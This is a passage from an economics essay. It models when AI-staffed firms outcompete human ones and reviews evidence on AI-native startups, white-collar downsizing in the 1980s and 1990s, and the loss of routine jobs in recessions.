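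1 + *a*′(0) ÷ *a*(0) ≤ *w* ÷ *r*,

where *a*′(0) is the rate at which output per member changes as an all-AI firm starts to take on people. The left side is the value of adding one person to an all-AI firm, relative to the value of one more AI copy. This case is likely when people and AI coordinate equally well and are good at different tasks.

If a mixed firm always does worse than that average, the curve is convex and firms employ either people or AI. Provided that AI firms are already active, everyone has a job while

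*a*(0) ÷ *r* < *a*(1) ÷ *w*,

and nobody does once the inequality reverses. This can happen when people and AI have the same task skills but one side coordinates better. The better coordinators do best in a large firm, and adding weaker ones spoils that advantage. As AI improves, the curve can change from concave to convex, so an industry might lose jobs gradually for a while and then lose the rest at once.

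In the sudden case, wages fall steadily while employment does not change, which gives some warning of the job losses. While both kinds of firm are active, the human wage is *r* × *a*(1) ÷ *a*(0), as long as that is more than people could earn elsewhere. With the numbers in the table, the wage is about 13 percent above what they could earn elsewhere when the AI's coordination score is 0.80, and almost equal to it at 0.85. If employers could not cut pay, as real employers often can't, the AI firms would win earlier.

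The sudden job losses in the model depend on strong assumptions. The proposition assumes that everyone is identical, so every human firm becomes too expensive at the same moment. If some were more efficient than others, they would close at different times, just as firms with different thresholds cut their surplus staff in different years. The model also compares the industry only before and after each improvement in AI, as if customers switched immediately and new firms needed no time to grow. "Unemployment" in the model means leaving the industry for whatever else people could do, so we can infer little from it about the national rate. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, limited computing capacity and long supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over a market.

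The model has no slack either, because every firm produces at the lowest possible cost. If we add slack by making a tenth of the people in the human firms surplus, as in the example firm before it has any AI, output per person falls from 13.8 to 12.4. The AI firms then become cheaper when their coordination score reaches about 0.81. The human firms can dismiss the surplus tenth, return to 13.8 and compete until the score reaches about 0.85, when the remaining staff lose their jobs. So slack brings the first losses forward and lets the human firms respond with one round of cuts, but it does not change when they close.

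### AI-based rivals in 2026

Current AI systems seem to fall well short of these coordination scores. Imas and colleagues cite estimates from 2026 that the output of a team of AI agents grows with the number of agents raised to a power of 0.48 to 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by about 40 to 60 percent. This power corresponds to the coordination score in the model, although the estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents.

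AI that coordinates poorly can still threaten human firms, because it can compensate with greater skill at tasks. Under the example's formulas, an AI with a coordination score of 0.68 would match the human team if its task skills were about 5.7 instead of 4.

Startups built around AI already have 25 percent fewer staff than other startups of the same age and industry, according to Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026). They also have smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers, yet investors value them about as highly. Kim and Koning attribute much of this to companies that build AI into the product they sell, rather than only giving their staff AI tools. Their sample covers startups that first raised financing or entered the startup program Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, including nearly 2,900 Y Combinator companies, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer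 workers?*.

UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes a study of nearly 95,000 American startups, which found that generative AI helps them raise money and reach other milestones with fewer workers. This weakens the old link between a startup's growth and its hiring.

The example firm could match a rival with 25 percent fewer staff, since in the fourth year it needs 27 percent fewer people than it employs. But the 25 percent figure compares startups with other startups, which are usually small, so an established company may face a larger gap. High valuations also reflect investors' hopes and do not show that these companies have taken customers from anyone.

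Fewer staff do not necessarily mean lower costs. Walker (2026) reports in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that AI startups spend as much as before or more, because payments for AI models replace payroll. Their revenue is growing very fast, so their cost per dollar of sales may still be falling. If it is not, they can undercut established firms only as long as investors are willing to cover the losses.

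Freelancers may already be losing work in this way. Imas and colleagues cite studies of online platforms where the number of jobs and the earnings of freelancers fell after generative AI appeared, and the remaining jobs became more complex. They consider this the clearest disruption so far and consistent with their proposition, since a person working alone has no team whose combined skills could outperform the AI. Freelancers also have no employer to keep paying them while it waits to see whether the work comes back.

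## White-collar downsizing and changes of ownership

Most of the jobs that disappeared at the ore mines were manual. For offices, the closest precedent is the wave of white-collar layoffs at large American companies in the 1980s and 1990s. Jacoby (1999), in *Are career jobs headed for extinction?*, notes that IBM, Kodak and Digital Equipment, which had never made a major layoff, dismissed thousands of office workers. Large companies then faced stronger foreign rivals, and many had shareholders willing to sell to a hostile bidder. If such pressures made companies lay off workers they had not needed for years, they could also make companies lay off workers whose work AI takes over.

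### Imports, mergers and office staff

Nonproduction workers' share of American manufacturing employment rose from 28 percent in 1973 to 35 percent in 1987, according to Caves and Krepps. In the typical industry, the number of executives and managers grew about 21 percentage points more than output during the 1970s, while the number of professional and technical staff grew less than output.

To find out whether some of this growth was fat, Caves and Krepps looked at what happened when companies came under pressure. If offices carry slack, a shock to profits should reduce office staff by more than the fall in output explains. They studied two shocks, rising imports and mergers, in roughly 100 manufacturing industries between 1967 and 1986. For each period of four or five years they estimated an equation of this form:

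growth in office staff = *a* + *b* × growth in output + *c* × growth in office pay relative to factory pay + *d* × rise in the import share + *e* × share of assets in related mergers + *f* × share of assets in unrelated mergers

The *b* and *c* terms account for ordinary reasons to hire more or fewer office workers. A negative *d*, *e* or *f* means that the shock reduced the number of office workers further. In a related merger the buyer is in a similar business, while in an unrelated one it is usually a conglomerate, a company that owns many different businesses.

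Over the whole period, a 10 percent rise in output went with about 4.6 percent more office staff, but imports and mergers had no clear effect. But for 1982 to 1986, Caves and Krepps found that a rise of five percentage points in the import share reduced office staff by 1 to 4 percent. The higher figure includes people in head offices and other sites away from the factories. An industry with 1,000 office workers would have lost 10 to 40 of them, in addition to any it lost because it was producing less. If 100 of the 1,000 were surplus, as in the example firm, most of that surplus would have remained after the rise in imports.

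Unrelated mergers were associated with larger office staffs in the 1970s, although the evidence is weak, and with smaller ones after 1982. That fits the history of conglomerates, which companies built in the 1960s and 1970s and raiders broke up in the 1980s. But the estimate for the 1980s is implausibly large, and Caves and Krepps do not believe it themselves. It implies that an industry would lose 12 percent of its office staff if 5 percent of its assets changed hands.

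A related merger involving 5 percent of an industry's assets reduced office staff by about 1 percent in industries where companies spent little on research, but raised it by over 1 percent where they spent more than the median. A buyer in a research-heavy industry may want the other company's office staff, so a change of owner does not always lead to cuts.

### How much the industry evidence can bear

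Caves and Krepps claim only that fat is enough to explain some of the cuts. To show that those cuts could not have happened without fat, they would have to rule out every reason a company without it might shrink its offices after an import surge.

The economists who discussed the paper at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, doubted even the weaker claim. Michelle White pointed out that the theory concerns executives and their assistants, but nonproduction workers also include sales agents, researchers and payroll clerks. The data also stop in 1986, before the deepest cuts. Henry Farber, a labor economist at Princeton, objected that if imports and mergers discipline managers, they should do so in every period, but the effect appears only after 1982.

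Other participants offered explanations that did not involve slack. Martin Baily suggested that foreign competition makes companies abandon some markets, so they no longer need the staff who served those markets. Henry Ergas thought computers had standardized tasks such as invoicing, so clerks who had once been hard to replace lost the bargaining power that had protected their jobs.

Ergas's suggestion matters for AI because a technology can lead a firm to shed slack without doing the work of the people who leave. Suppose an experienced claims handler knows how to deal with hundreds of unusual cases, and her department has kept two surplus colleagues partly because managers are afraid to upset her. If an AI system records what she knows, the managers no longer depend on her goodwill, and all three jobs become less secure.

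### What investors thought of the cuts

Caves and Krepps collected 513 announcements of job cuts that the *Wall Street Journal* reported between 1987 and 1991. Over a three-day window, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.65 percent relative to the market. A job cut can lower the share price by revealing that business is worse than investors thought, or raise it by revealing that managers are finally dealing with waste.

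Share prices fell by only 0.73 percent when the announcement of job cuts mentioned white-collar layoffs, compared with 2.03 percent when it did not. Other things equal, dismissing 10 percent of the staff lowered the share price by about 2.3 percent if the cuts did not include office workers, but raised it by about 0.6 percent if they did. Investors responded clearly to white-collar cuts only when a company laid people off rather than relying on voluntary departures. That gave managers who cared about the share price a reason to lay people off instead of cutting jobs more gently through attrition.

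The pattern was strongest at companies with high overhead costs per employee. In that group, white-collar layoffs raised the predicted share price if the company dismissed between 2.3 and 20.9 percent of its staff. By these estimates, shares in the example firm would rise about 1.5 percent if it dismissed its original 100 surplus staff, and fall 2.6 percent if it waited and dismissed 267. If it announced a reorganization at the same time, any cut below 27 percent would raise the price.

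A rise of 1.5 percent is small if those 100 people had nothing to do. In the example, the firm would save $10 million a year on a payroll of $100 million. If it has the proportions of Shleifer and Summers's typical company, its profit is about $14 million, so the saving would raise profit by 70 percent. Investors may have expected the cuts, and bad news may have offset some of the rise. But the gap is so wide that investors probably thought most of the dismissed staff had been doing something useful, or that the company would spend much of the saving on replacing them. The reactions also measure gains to shareholders, who can profit when a company breaks its implicit promises to older employees, even if none of those employees were idle.

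### Buying a company in order to cut its staff

New owners removed slack at the Robe River mine although no rival threatened it, and the same can happen in an office. The example firm's managers require investments to pay back within two years, so they will not spend $35 million once to save $10 million a year. If investors value the firm at ten times its yearly profit, it is worth $143 million. A buyer who made the cuts would raise that value to $243 million, or $208 million after the one-time cost. The buyer could offer shareholders about $200 million, 40 percent more than the market price, and still make about $8 million.

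The buyer gains because it is willing to wait longer than the managers for the savings from job cuts. The threat of a bid may be enough to cause these cuts, since managers who expect one can make the cuts themselves and keep their jobs.

The evidence from the period fits this account fairly well. Caves and Krepps cite a study by Frank Lichtenberg and Donald Siegel (1990) of employment at American manufacturers that changed hands. Between 1977 and 1982, employment in head offices and similar support sites grew 15.7 percent less after a change of control than where control did not change. Most of that period came before the import squeeze and before personal computers reached most offices, so new owners seem to have held down this employment without needing either.

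In *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) found that layoffs were common in the takeover battles of the mid-1980s and fell mainly on office staff, but that the savings could explain only a minor part of the premium buyers paid. Much of the gain came from selling divisions to companies in the same line of business. New owners therefore often cut surplus staff as part of a larger plan, which makes it hard to tell how many of the layoffs would have been worthwhile without the rest of the plan.

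Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) tested the opposite change in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which protected some managers but not others. Wages rose at the protected companies, especially for white-collar workers. These companies closed fewer old plants but opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. This fits Hicks's idea that managers want a quiet life better than the idea that they want to build empires. It also suggests that slack protects people in existing jobs partly at the expense of people who would have worked in the new plants.

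Private-equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within a few years, have since become common new owners. *The (Heterogenous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis and colleagues, 2019) compares thousands of American companies bought out between 1980 and 2013 with similar companies. Over two years, employment fell by 13 percent relative to the comparison companies when the acquired company had been listed on the stock market, and rose by 13 percent when it had already been in private hands. One would expect this if listed companies, which have many scattered shareholders, carry more slack, and private companies more often lack money to grow.

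The closest parallel to AI comes from private equity buyouts in Sweden. Olsson and Tåg (2017), in *Private Equity, Layoffs, and Job Polarization*, followed individual workers after these buyouts. Most were no more likely to become unemployed than other workers. But the risk doubled for those at less productive companies who did routine work or work that could move abroad. Olsson and Tåg think the new owners carried out automation and offshoring that the old managers had put off. If so, companies that are slow to use AI today may become attractive buyout targets, and their employees could lose their jobs soon after a sale, even though the technology had been available for years.

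### IBM, AT&T and the cuts of the 1990s

The cuts continued into the 1990s at some of the best-known American employers. In a 1996 article defending downsizing, the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, listed ten companies that had cut a total of almost 850,000 jobs since 1990. Their combined staff fell by 29 percent but their sales fell by only 9 percent after inflation, so sales per worker rose by 28 percent. Output per worker across the economy grew by about 8 percent over the same five years. IBM cut about 122,000 jobs, a third of its total, and its sales per worker rose by a third.

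The figures appear to show firms cutting slack, but they combine layoffs with sales of whole divisions. Sears, which topped the list with 185,000 fewer employees, had given up its insurance and stockbroking businesses, and many of the "lost" jobs had moved to new companies. Sales per worker also rise when a company pays an outside firm to run its payroll or cafeteria, because the people who do the work are no longer its employees.

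The cuts could seem sudden to employees. "In January I was told my job was the safest in the nation," said a former IBM employee whom Jacoby quotes, and in February the staff heard that half the jobs would go. But companies often cut fewer jobs than they announced. In January 1996 AT&T announced that it would eliminate 40,000 jobs, but three years later its staff had shrunk by only 20,000 because it had also hired people. Jacoby thinks companies tried to impress investors by announcing the highest number they could justify, and then made some of the reductions through transfers, early retirement and unfilled vacancies.

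Other communications companies, including SBC and MCI, added many more jobs than AT&T cut over the same period. Sears's competitors, including Wal-Mart and Home Depot, added over 700,000 jobs. But a planner dismissed from Sears's head office could not easily become a shop assistant at Wal-Mart.

### How many managers lost their jobs

Since 1984 the US government has asked a large sample of people every two years whether they lost a job because a plant closed, work was slack or the employer abolished their position. *The Changing Face of Job Loss in the United States, 1981-1995* (Farber, 1997) uses the answers to measure the wave. A manager who loses a job in a restructuring is likely to report "position abolished", though Farber warns that people in the same situation may answer differently. The table gives the percentage of workers who lost a job over each three-year period.

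| Years | Managers, all three reasons | Managers, position abolished | Craft workers, operatives and laborers, all three reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–83 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 21.2 |
| 1983–85 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 |
| 1985–87 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 12.8 |
| 1987–89 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| 1989–91 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 17.3 |
| 1991–93 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 13.7 |
| 1993–95 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 13.5 |

At the peak, employers were eliminating the jobs of about 1 percent of managers a year, more than double the rate of the late 1980s. Blue-collar workers were still far more likely to lose their jobs. The figures cover companies of every size, so the rate at the largest companies was probably higher. Even so, the cuts were small compared with the surplus that Andreessen sees in large companies today, and they built up over several years.

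Farber considers two explanations for the higher rate of job loss among managers. Companies may have stopped offering long-term employment, in which case the rate would stay high. Or they may have made a one-time adjustment because computers and new ways of organizing work let them operate with fewer managers. The decline in that rate after 1993 fits the one-time adjustment, and it would also fit the removal of a surplus. But the rate at which employers abolished college graduates' jobs rose again, from 2.7 percent in 1991–93 to 3.2 percent in 1993–95, so the cuts may have shifted from managers to other educated staff.

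The survey probably misses much of the shrinkage because it does not count jobs left unfilled after people quit. John Haltiwanger, commenting on the paper, estimated that more than 20 percent of jobs disappeared at shrinking workplaces over a typical three-year period, while about 12 percent of workers reported losing one. Some of the gap comes from people who lost two jobs but were counted only once. Haltiwanger thinks attrition and hiring freezes may be the most important reason for the rest. Even in a period famous for mass layoffs, companies seem to have made many of their cuts by not replacing people who left.

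According to Caves and Krepps, fewer than half of the executives and managers who lost jobs in the mid-1980s found similar work. Among people who moved from one full-time job to another in 1993–95, those whose employers had abolished their positions earned about 13 percent less than before, while those whose plants had closed earned 9 percent less. The larger loss suggests that employers had been paying the first group more than other companies would. The extra pay could have been for skills that only the old employer could use, part of an unwritten bargain, or a result of slack.

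### Layoffs during an expansion

Levanon expects a recession to set off the layoffs that AI has made possible, but the downsizing of the 1990s only partly fits that pattern. Employers abolished managers' jobs fastest in the two or three years around and after the recession of July 1990 to March 1991. Unemployment then fell from 7.4 percent in 1992 to 5.6 percent in 1995, yet they were still abolishing those jobs at almost twice the rate of the late 1980s. White-collar losses had also begun before the recession. Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1993) reports that managers, professionals and clerical workers accounted for 65 percent of the rise in unemployment in the year to August 1990.

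Farber found that 15.1 percent of all workers lost a job in 1993–95, more than in 1981–83, when unemployment averaged 9 percent. But more than a third of these losses were classified as "other". Katharine Abraham, who then ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, argued that a change in the survey's wording had probably drawn in people who left by choice. When interviewers went back to a sample of the "other" group, at most 31 percent gave a reason that counted as displacement.

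Without that group, the rate for 1993–95 is about 9.5 percent, lower than the 11 percent of 1981–83 but well above the 7 percent of 1987–89, when the economy was about as strong. *Job Loss in the United States, 1981-2001*, a later paper by Farber, also found more job loss in the mid-1990s than expected given the strong labor market.

Pressures other than a recession can therefore lead firms to cut surplus staff. The recession may still have started some of the cuts, because in Koenders and Rogerson's model a firm can take years to finish reorganizing. But it cannot explain why companies such as AT&T announced new cuts in 1996, five years into the recovery. Those companies were responding to pressure from investors and rivals, which can come in good years as well as bad.

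### Whether the cuts removed slack or damaged the companies

If the dismissed staff had been surplus, the companies that cut should have become more productive. Many did, but so did companies that were growing. In *Downsizing and Productivity Growth*, Baily, Bartelsman and Haltiwanger (1996) followed individual American factories through the 1980s. Factories that raised both productivity and employment contributed almost as much to manufacturing productivity growth as factories that raised productivity while cutting jobs. In his comment on Farber's paper, Haltiwanger adds that about half of the productivity growth in the average manufacturing industry came from production moving from less productive factories to more productive ones.

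Cutting staff was one of several ways to raise productivity, and the national figures cannot show how much of the gain came from removing slack. *Reducing Slack* (Love and Nohria, 2005) examined the 100 largest American industrial companies between 1977 and 1993. Downsizing was more likely to improve results if the company had a lot of slack beforehand, if the changes were broad and if the company acted before it was forced to. If the same holds for AI, companies that keep surplus staff until a crisis will have more slack to remove than those that act early, but they will remove it at a worse time.

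Some companies did cut people they needed. Jacoby reports that companies that had replaced permanent staff with contractors and temporary workers found that customer service suffered. Winter's idea of "unconventional assets" would explain this, since a company that cuts staff can lose knowledge that was in nobody's job description.

### Whether management shrank at all

David Gordon, an economist at the New School for Social Research, argued in *Fat and Mean* (1996) that the downsizing of American management was a myth, because managers and supervisors were a growing share of the workforce in the 1990s. He thought companies that held down wages had to hire more supervisors to keep unhappy workers on task.

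Other data support Gordon's figures. Jacoby also finds that managers' share of the workforce rose in the 1990s, because companies hired more managers than they dismissed. The statistics in Caves and Krepps show the same for the 1980s. Makers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, employed 19 percent more executives and managers in 1987 than in 1983, while their total employment rose by less than 7 percent. Robert Lawrence, an economist at the Brookings meeting, saw little sign of a white-collar shakeout in manufacturing, though he thought one was under way in services.

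The layoffs and the growth happened together. IBM could dismiss managers while other companies hired them, and a company could cut a layer of planners and then recruit specialists in software or marketing. The growth does not prove that the dismissed managers were necessary, because some of the new ones may have been surplus too. Gordon's and Williamson's accounts both predict that management ranks will grow back after a cut, either because companies want more supervision or because executives like having staff.

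The totals do show that American companies wanted more managers in the 1990s than in the 1980s. Jacoby cites a recruitment agency that found managers at some downsizing companies had several job offers before the layoffs took place. This rising demand kept the release of slack from showing up in national statistics and softened its effect on many of the managers involved. Managers would have less protection if AI lowered demand for them at most companies at once.

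## Whether technology-related job losses bunch in recessions

The downsizing of the 1990s continued well into an expansion. People who expect the next recession to bring the AI layoffs usually point instead to the routine jobs held by clerks, sales staff and machine operators. These jobs consist mostly of tasks that follow set procedures, and computers and automatic machines have taken over many of those tasks since the 1980s. The United States lost a large share of its routine jobs after 1990, mostly in and around three recessions.

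### Three steps down

*Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2012) sorts American occupations by whether the work is mainly mental or physical, and whether a person could do it by following well-defined instructions. Managers, doctors and computer programmers do nonroutine mental work. Janitors, bartenders and home care aides do nonroutine physical work. All other occupations form a single routine group, which includes secretaries, bank tellers, shop assistants, mechanics and assembly workers. Most of these routine jobs pay middling wages. The group's share of American employment fell from 56 percent in 1982 to 42 percent in 2017.

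A falling share need not mean fewer jobs, because the other groups were growing. So Jaimovich and Siu divided the number of routine workers by the population aged 16 and over for each month. The ratio was roughly level until the late 1980s, then fell by a quarter between 1990 and 2017. It fell about 5 percent during and after the recession that ended in 1991, about 6 percent in the two years around the end of the 2001 recession, and about 11 percent in the two years around the end of the 2007–09 recession.

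To measure the bunching, they drew a window around each recession, from six months before the economy peaked to six months after it hit bottom. They found that 88 percent of the decline in routine employment per person since 1990 fell inside the three windows. By the official recession dates, the windows cover 70 months, about a fifth of the period. Routine employment per person therefore shrank by more than 4 percent a year inside the windows and by less than 0.2 percent a year outside them.

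The better-known figure, 92 percent, comes from the first version of the paper and appears in the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2013 summary, *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*. The 88 percent figure comes from the November 2018 revision, which preceded the paper's publication in a journal in 2020. The revision covers several more years of slow decline after 2009, which probably explains the difference.

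Office jobs started falling later than factory jobs. According to *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014), the share of the population in routine manual jobs fell from 20.2 percent around 1980 to 12.2 percent at the end of 2012. The share in clerical and sales jobs grew through the 1980s, peaked at 18.2 percent in the 1990s and fell to 14.8 percent by the end of 2012. About two-thirds of that drop came after the start of 2007, so the evidence that office jobs disappear in recessions depends heavily on one very deep recession.

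### Recoveries without routine jobs

After the three recessions between 1970 and 1982, employment per person took about four months on average to start rising again. After the next three it took 21 months, although output recovered about as quickly as before. Jaimovich and Siu trace these jobless recoveries to routine jobs.

They estimated how total employment would have behaved if routine jobs had come back as they used to. They left nonroutine employment as it was and replaced routine employment after each recent recession with its average path after the three early ones, rescaled to fit the size of the recent fall. The table compares the results with actual employment.

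| Recession ended | Months until employment rose, actual | Months until employment rose, if routine jobs had recovered as before | Months to regain the level at the recession's end, actual | Months to regain that level, if routine jobs had recovered as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 17 | 5 | 31 | 10 or fewer |
| 2001 | 23 | 5 | 55 | 10 or fewer |
| 2009 | 23 | 7 | 76 | 18 |

When they did the same for nonroutine jobs, total employment showed no clear recovery. State data show a similar pattern. In the two years after the recession of the early 1980s, the median affected state gained 1.56 times as many jobs per person as it had lost. After 2009, the median state kept losing jobs, but it would have gained 1.28 times as many as it had lost if its routine jobs had recovered as they did in the 1980s.

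This accounting exercise identifies the jobs that did not come back, but it doesn't establish the cause, which could be computers, imports or anything else that changed after the mid-1980s.

Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, used a statistical model to divide 21 groups of occupations into two clusters by how their employment moved over the business cycle from 1976 to 2013. The model had no information about the tasks involved, but its clusters matched the routine and nonroutine groups almost perfectly. It also placed a break in these employment patterns at the recession of 1990–91. Before the break, the employment growth common to routine occupations was 0.16 percent a quarter in expansions and minus 0.7 percent in recessions. Afterwards, it was about zero in expansions and minus 1.24 percent in recessions.

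Gaggl and Kaufmann found a smaller role for routine jobs in their version of the "what if" exercise. After allowing for shocks to particular occupations, they estimated that without the break in routine jobs, total employment would have taken about 13 quarters to return to its 2009 level. Jaimovich and Siu's estimate was 6 quarters, and the actual recovery took about 25. Recoveries were also slower because growth in nonroutine jobs during expansions had halved since 1990. Office support jobs responded only about a fifth as strongly as machine operator jobs to the ups and downs that routine jobs shared. If AI mainly affects offices, its job losses may bunch less in recessions than those from factory automation did.

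### Why firms might wait for a slump

Koenders and Rogerson argue that firms lose less output by reorganizing in a slump, and Levanon argues that managers can cut jobs in a recession without embarrassment. Firms may also have to change to survive, as the iron ore mines did when they gave up their work rules.

These reasons lead to different predictions about job losses from AI. If firms cut jobs in recessions because lost output costs less then, any broad slump should bring cuts. If they otherwise hold back because layoffs are embarrassing, a prominent example such as Block's could have the same effect as a recession. If they cut to survive, the losses should come mainly at firms in trouble, and a profitable insurer could keep its surplus staff through a mild recession. None of the studies of routine jobs can separate the three reasons, because they track occupations rather than firms.

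In a 2018 paper, Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn studied online job advertisements. Employers in the American cities that the 2007–09 recession hit hardest raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere did, especially for clerical and sales jobs. When many people are out of work, employers can ask for more skills even if the job hasn't changed. But the higher requirements were still there at the end of 2015, when unemployment was back to about 5 percent. Investment in equipment had also risen in the same cities.

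The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* describes this as the first direct evidence that the recession set off new adoption of technology. Hershbein and Kahn worry about the workers because a sudden change makes many people's skills outdated at once, leaving more of them to retrain in a given year than a gradual change would.

### Routine workers lose jobs in every recession

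Routine workers accounted for most job losses in recessions long before office computers. Jaimovich and Siu find that their share was 97 percent in each of the recessions that ended in 1970 and 1975. In the recession that ended in 1982, routine job losses exceeded the total net loss because nonroutine employment grew. In the three later recessions the routine share was 89, 91 and 94 percent. Since the share was no higher than before, heavy routine job losses in a recession are not a sign of technology. After 1990, however, the lost routine jobs stopped coming back.

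Manufacturing accounts for only 37 percent of the total loss of routine employment, which weakens the objection that "routine" is another word for factories and building sites, which always suffer in recessions. Manufacturing employment fell 26 percent between 2000 and 2019, mostly in and after recessions, according to Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge*, but routine employment per person outside manufacturing also fell, by about 20 percent after 1990. When Jaimovich and Siu gave manufacturing its old pattern of recovery and changed nothing else, the recoveries were still jobless. Education doesn't explain the pattern either. Among high school graduates, employment in routine jobs fell 13.2 percent in the 2007–09 recession, compared with 0.5 percent in nonroutine jobs.

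It is harder to show that technology is the cause. In *The Causes and Consequences of Economic Restructuring*, Figura and Wascher (2008) identified 17 of 59 American industries whose employment did unusually badly after 2000 and stayed weak. These industries employed 13.5 percent of workers and lost almost 2.5 million jobs in three years, more than the country's net loss. In 12 of the 17, output, prices and employment slowed together, which suggests that customers were buying less. Telephone companies had laid far more cable than anyone needed, and airlines lost passengers after the attacks of September 2001. Technology was important in only a few industries.

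Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2016) reached a similar view in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, using an economic model to calculate that advances in automation alone explain a relatively small part of the long-run decline in routine jobs.

### Fewer people hired back

Jobs can disappear in recessions without employers dismissing more people than they used to. Suppose a town has 1,000 routine jobs, and employers dismiss 100 people in every slump and hire 100 in every recovery. Then a new technology arrives, and they hire only 40 in each recovery. After three slumps and recoveries, the town has 820 routine jobs. The number of jobs fell only during the slumps, although employers dismissed no more people in each one than before.

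Cortes and colleagues, including Jaimovich and Siu, found something close to this. They used a government survey that interviews the same people in consecutive months to calculate how often people moved between routine jobs, other jobs, unemployment and being outside the labor force. Then they estimated how far routine employment would have fallen if particular rates of movement had stayed at their pre-decline levels.

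| Rate kept at its earlier level | Share of the decline avoided, to early 2007 | Share avoided, to end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people finding routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| People outside the labor force finding routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| Routine workers leaving the labor force | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

The decline in routine employment looks much more like reduced hiring than displacement. Changes in the rate at which routine workers became unemployed had almost no effect on it. In the late 1970s, an unemployed manual worker from a routine job had a 23 percent chance of being back in one a month later. From July 2009, the chance averaged 14 percent. Changes in the behavior of young people contributed the most to the decline.

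The survey does not separate people who quit from people whose employer dismissed them, so a fall in quits could mask a rise in layoffs. Data on moves straight from one job to another were too unreliable before 1994 to use in this calculation. The three rates also leave two-thirds of the decline before 2007 unexplained. The industries that Figura and Wascher picked out did rely on permanent layoffs, while the slowdown in the rest of the economy came entirely from creating fewer jobs. Both patterns can be true, since mass layoffs in a seventh of the workforce can occur without changing a national rate much.

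Cortes and colleagues conclude that recessions are too short to matter much for the long-run path of routine employment, which depends on how people move into and out of routine jobs during expansions. This is consistent with the 88 percent figure, because routine employment drops during the recession and the drop becomes permanent when the jobs aren't refilled in the years that follow.

### Other rich countries

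Middle-wage jobs shrank in most rich countries, so if technology causes jobless recoveries, jobless recoveries should also appear outside the United States. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) studied 71 recessions across 17 countries and 28 industries between 1970 and 2011. Employment did not recover significantly more slowly after 1985 than before, even though output did. Employment also recovered no worse in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots.

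The American figures in the same study do show the pattern. In the United States after 1985, employment growth in the first year after a recession worsened by about 2 percentage points, relative to the average industry, for an industry whose work was one standard deviation more routine than average. Across all 17 countries, the change was about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Jaimovich and Siu got a different result for 14 Western European countries. Before 1990, employment in the first year of a recovery rose on average by 1.4 times the number of jobs lost in the recession, and after 1990 it fell by a further 0.7 times that number. But these ratios varied widely between recessions, and they cover all jobs because comparable figures by occupation do not exist. Graetz and Michaels used annual data by industry instead of monthly data by occupation, which could blur a sharp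 effect. Their work concerns recoveries, but they also found some sign that recessions themselves had become worse for middle-skilled workers, so losses may still bunch in recessions in countries where the recovery is normal.

If the pattern is mainly American, the most likely reason is that American firms can let people go easily. Graetz and Michaels mention the decline of unions as a possible reason, as well as longer unemployment benefits, which may slow people's return to work. A French or German firm that has to negotiate cuts and pay for them might reduce the same surplus of workers through retirements.

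They also found that spending on computing rises and falls with the economy. This counts against the idea that firms turn to new technology in a slump, when they have less money to spend. Perhaps managers use slumps to reorganize around systems they bought earlier, as Levanon expects them to do with AI.

### The recession of 2020

The 2020 recession did not follow this pattern. American employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020, and nearly half of the lost jobs were back by June. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis' *Job Polarization, a 2023 Post-Pandemic Update* (2024) defines middle-wage jobs using the routine occupations in the earlier research. It finds that these jobs took 3 years to recover, compared with 7 years after the 2001 recession and 12 after 2007–09. Manufacturing employment had been falling for over a year before the pandemic, but CEPR, a research center in Washington,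 reports that it passed its February 2020 level in July 2022 and then rose slowly.

Employers had closed because of the pandemic, and many told their staff to expect to return. The recession lasted two months, so managers had little time to redesign work. Demand then grew so fast that firms struggled to fill vacancies, which made them unlikely to turn away competent clerks. A very deep recession can therefore leave routine jobs largely unchanged. The length of the recession and the strength of the recovery seem to matter as much as the number of people laid off at the start.

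### Whether the steps came from slack

None of these studies measures slack. They count the people in each occupation, but nobody recorded how many workers the firms needed. A drop in clerical jobs in 2009 could mean that banks dismissed clerks who had been short of work since 2004. It could equally mean that banks dismissed busy clerks when business collapsed, then found once business recovered that newer software could do the work.

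If firms build up surplus staff in good years, as Koenders and Rogerson's model implies, the biggest drops should follow the longest expansions, though this is only a rough test.

| Expansion | Length in years | What happened to routine jobs next |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–1990 | 7.7 | Fell about 5 percent |
| 1991–2001 | 10 | Fell about 6 percent |
| 2001–2007 | 6.1 | Fell about 11 percent |
| 2009–2020 | 10.7 | Recovered in about 3 years |

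The largest drop followed the shortest expansion, and recovery was quickest after the longest expansion. Four cases are weak evidence, and the 2007–09 recession was by far the most severe of the first three. Still, the depth of the recession explains these drops better than the time available to build up a backlog.

The low hiring after recessions is more consistent with slack, at least at first, because firms with surplus staff can put off recruiting, as they did in 1936. But a surplus would normally run out within a year or two of growth. At the end of 2017, more than eight years into the recovery, routine employment per person was still 3.9 percent below its level at the end of the recession. By then firms must have needed fewer routine workers or moved the work abroad.

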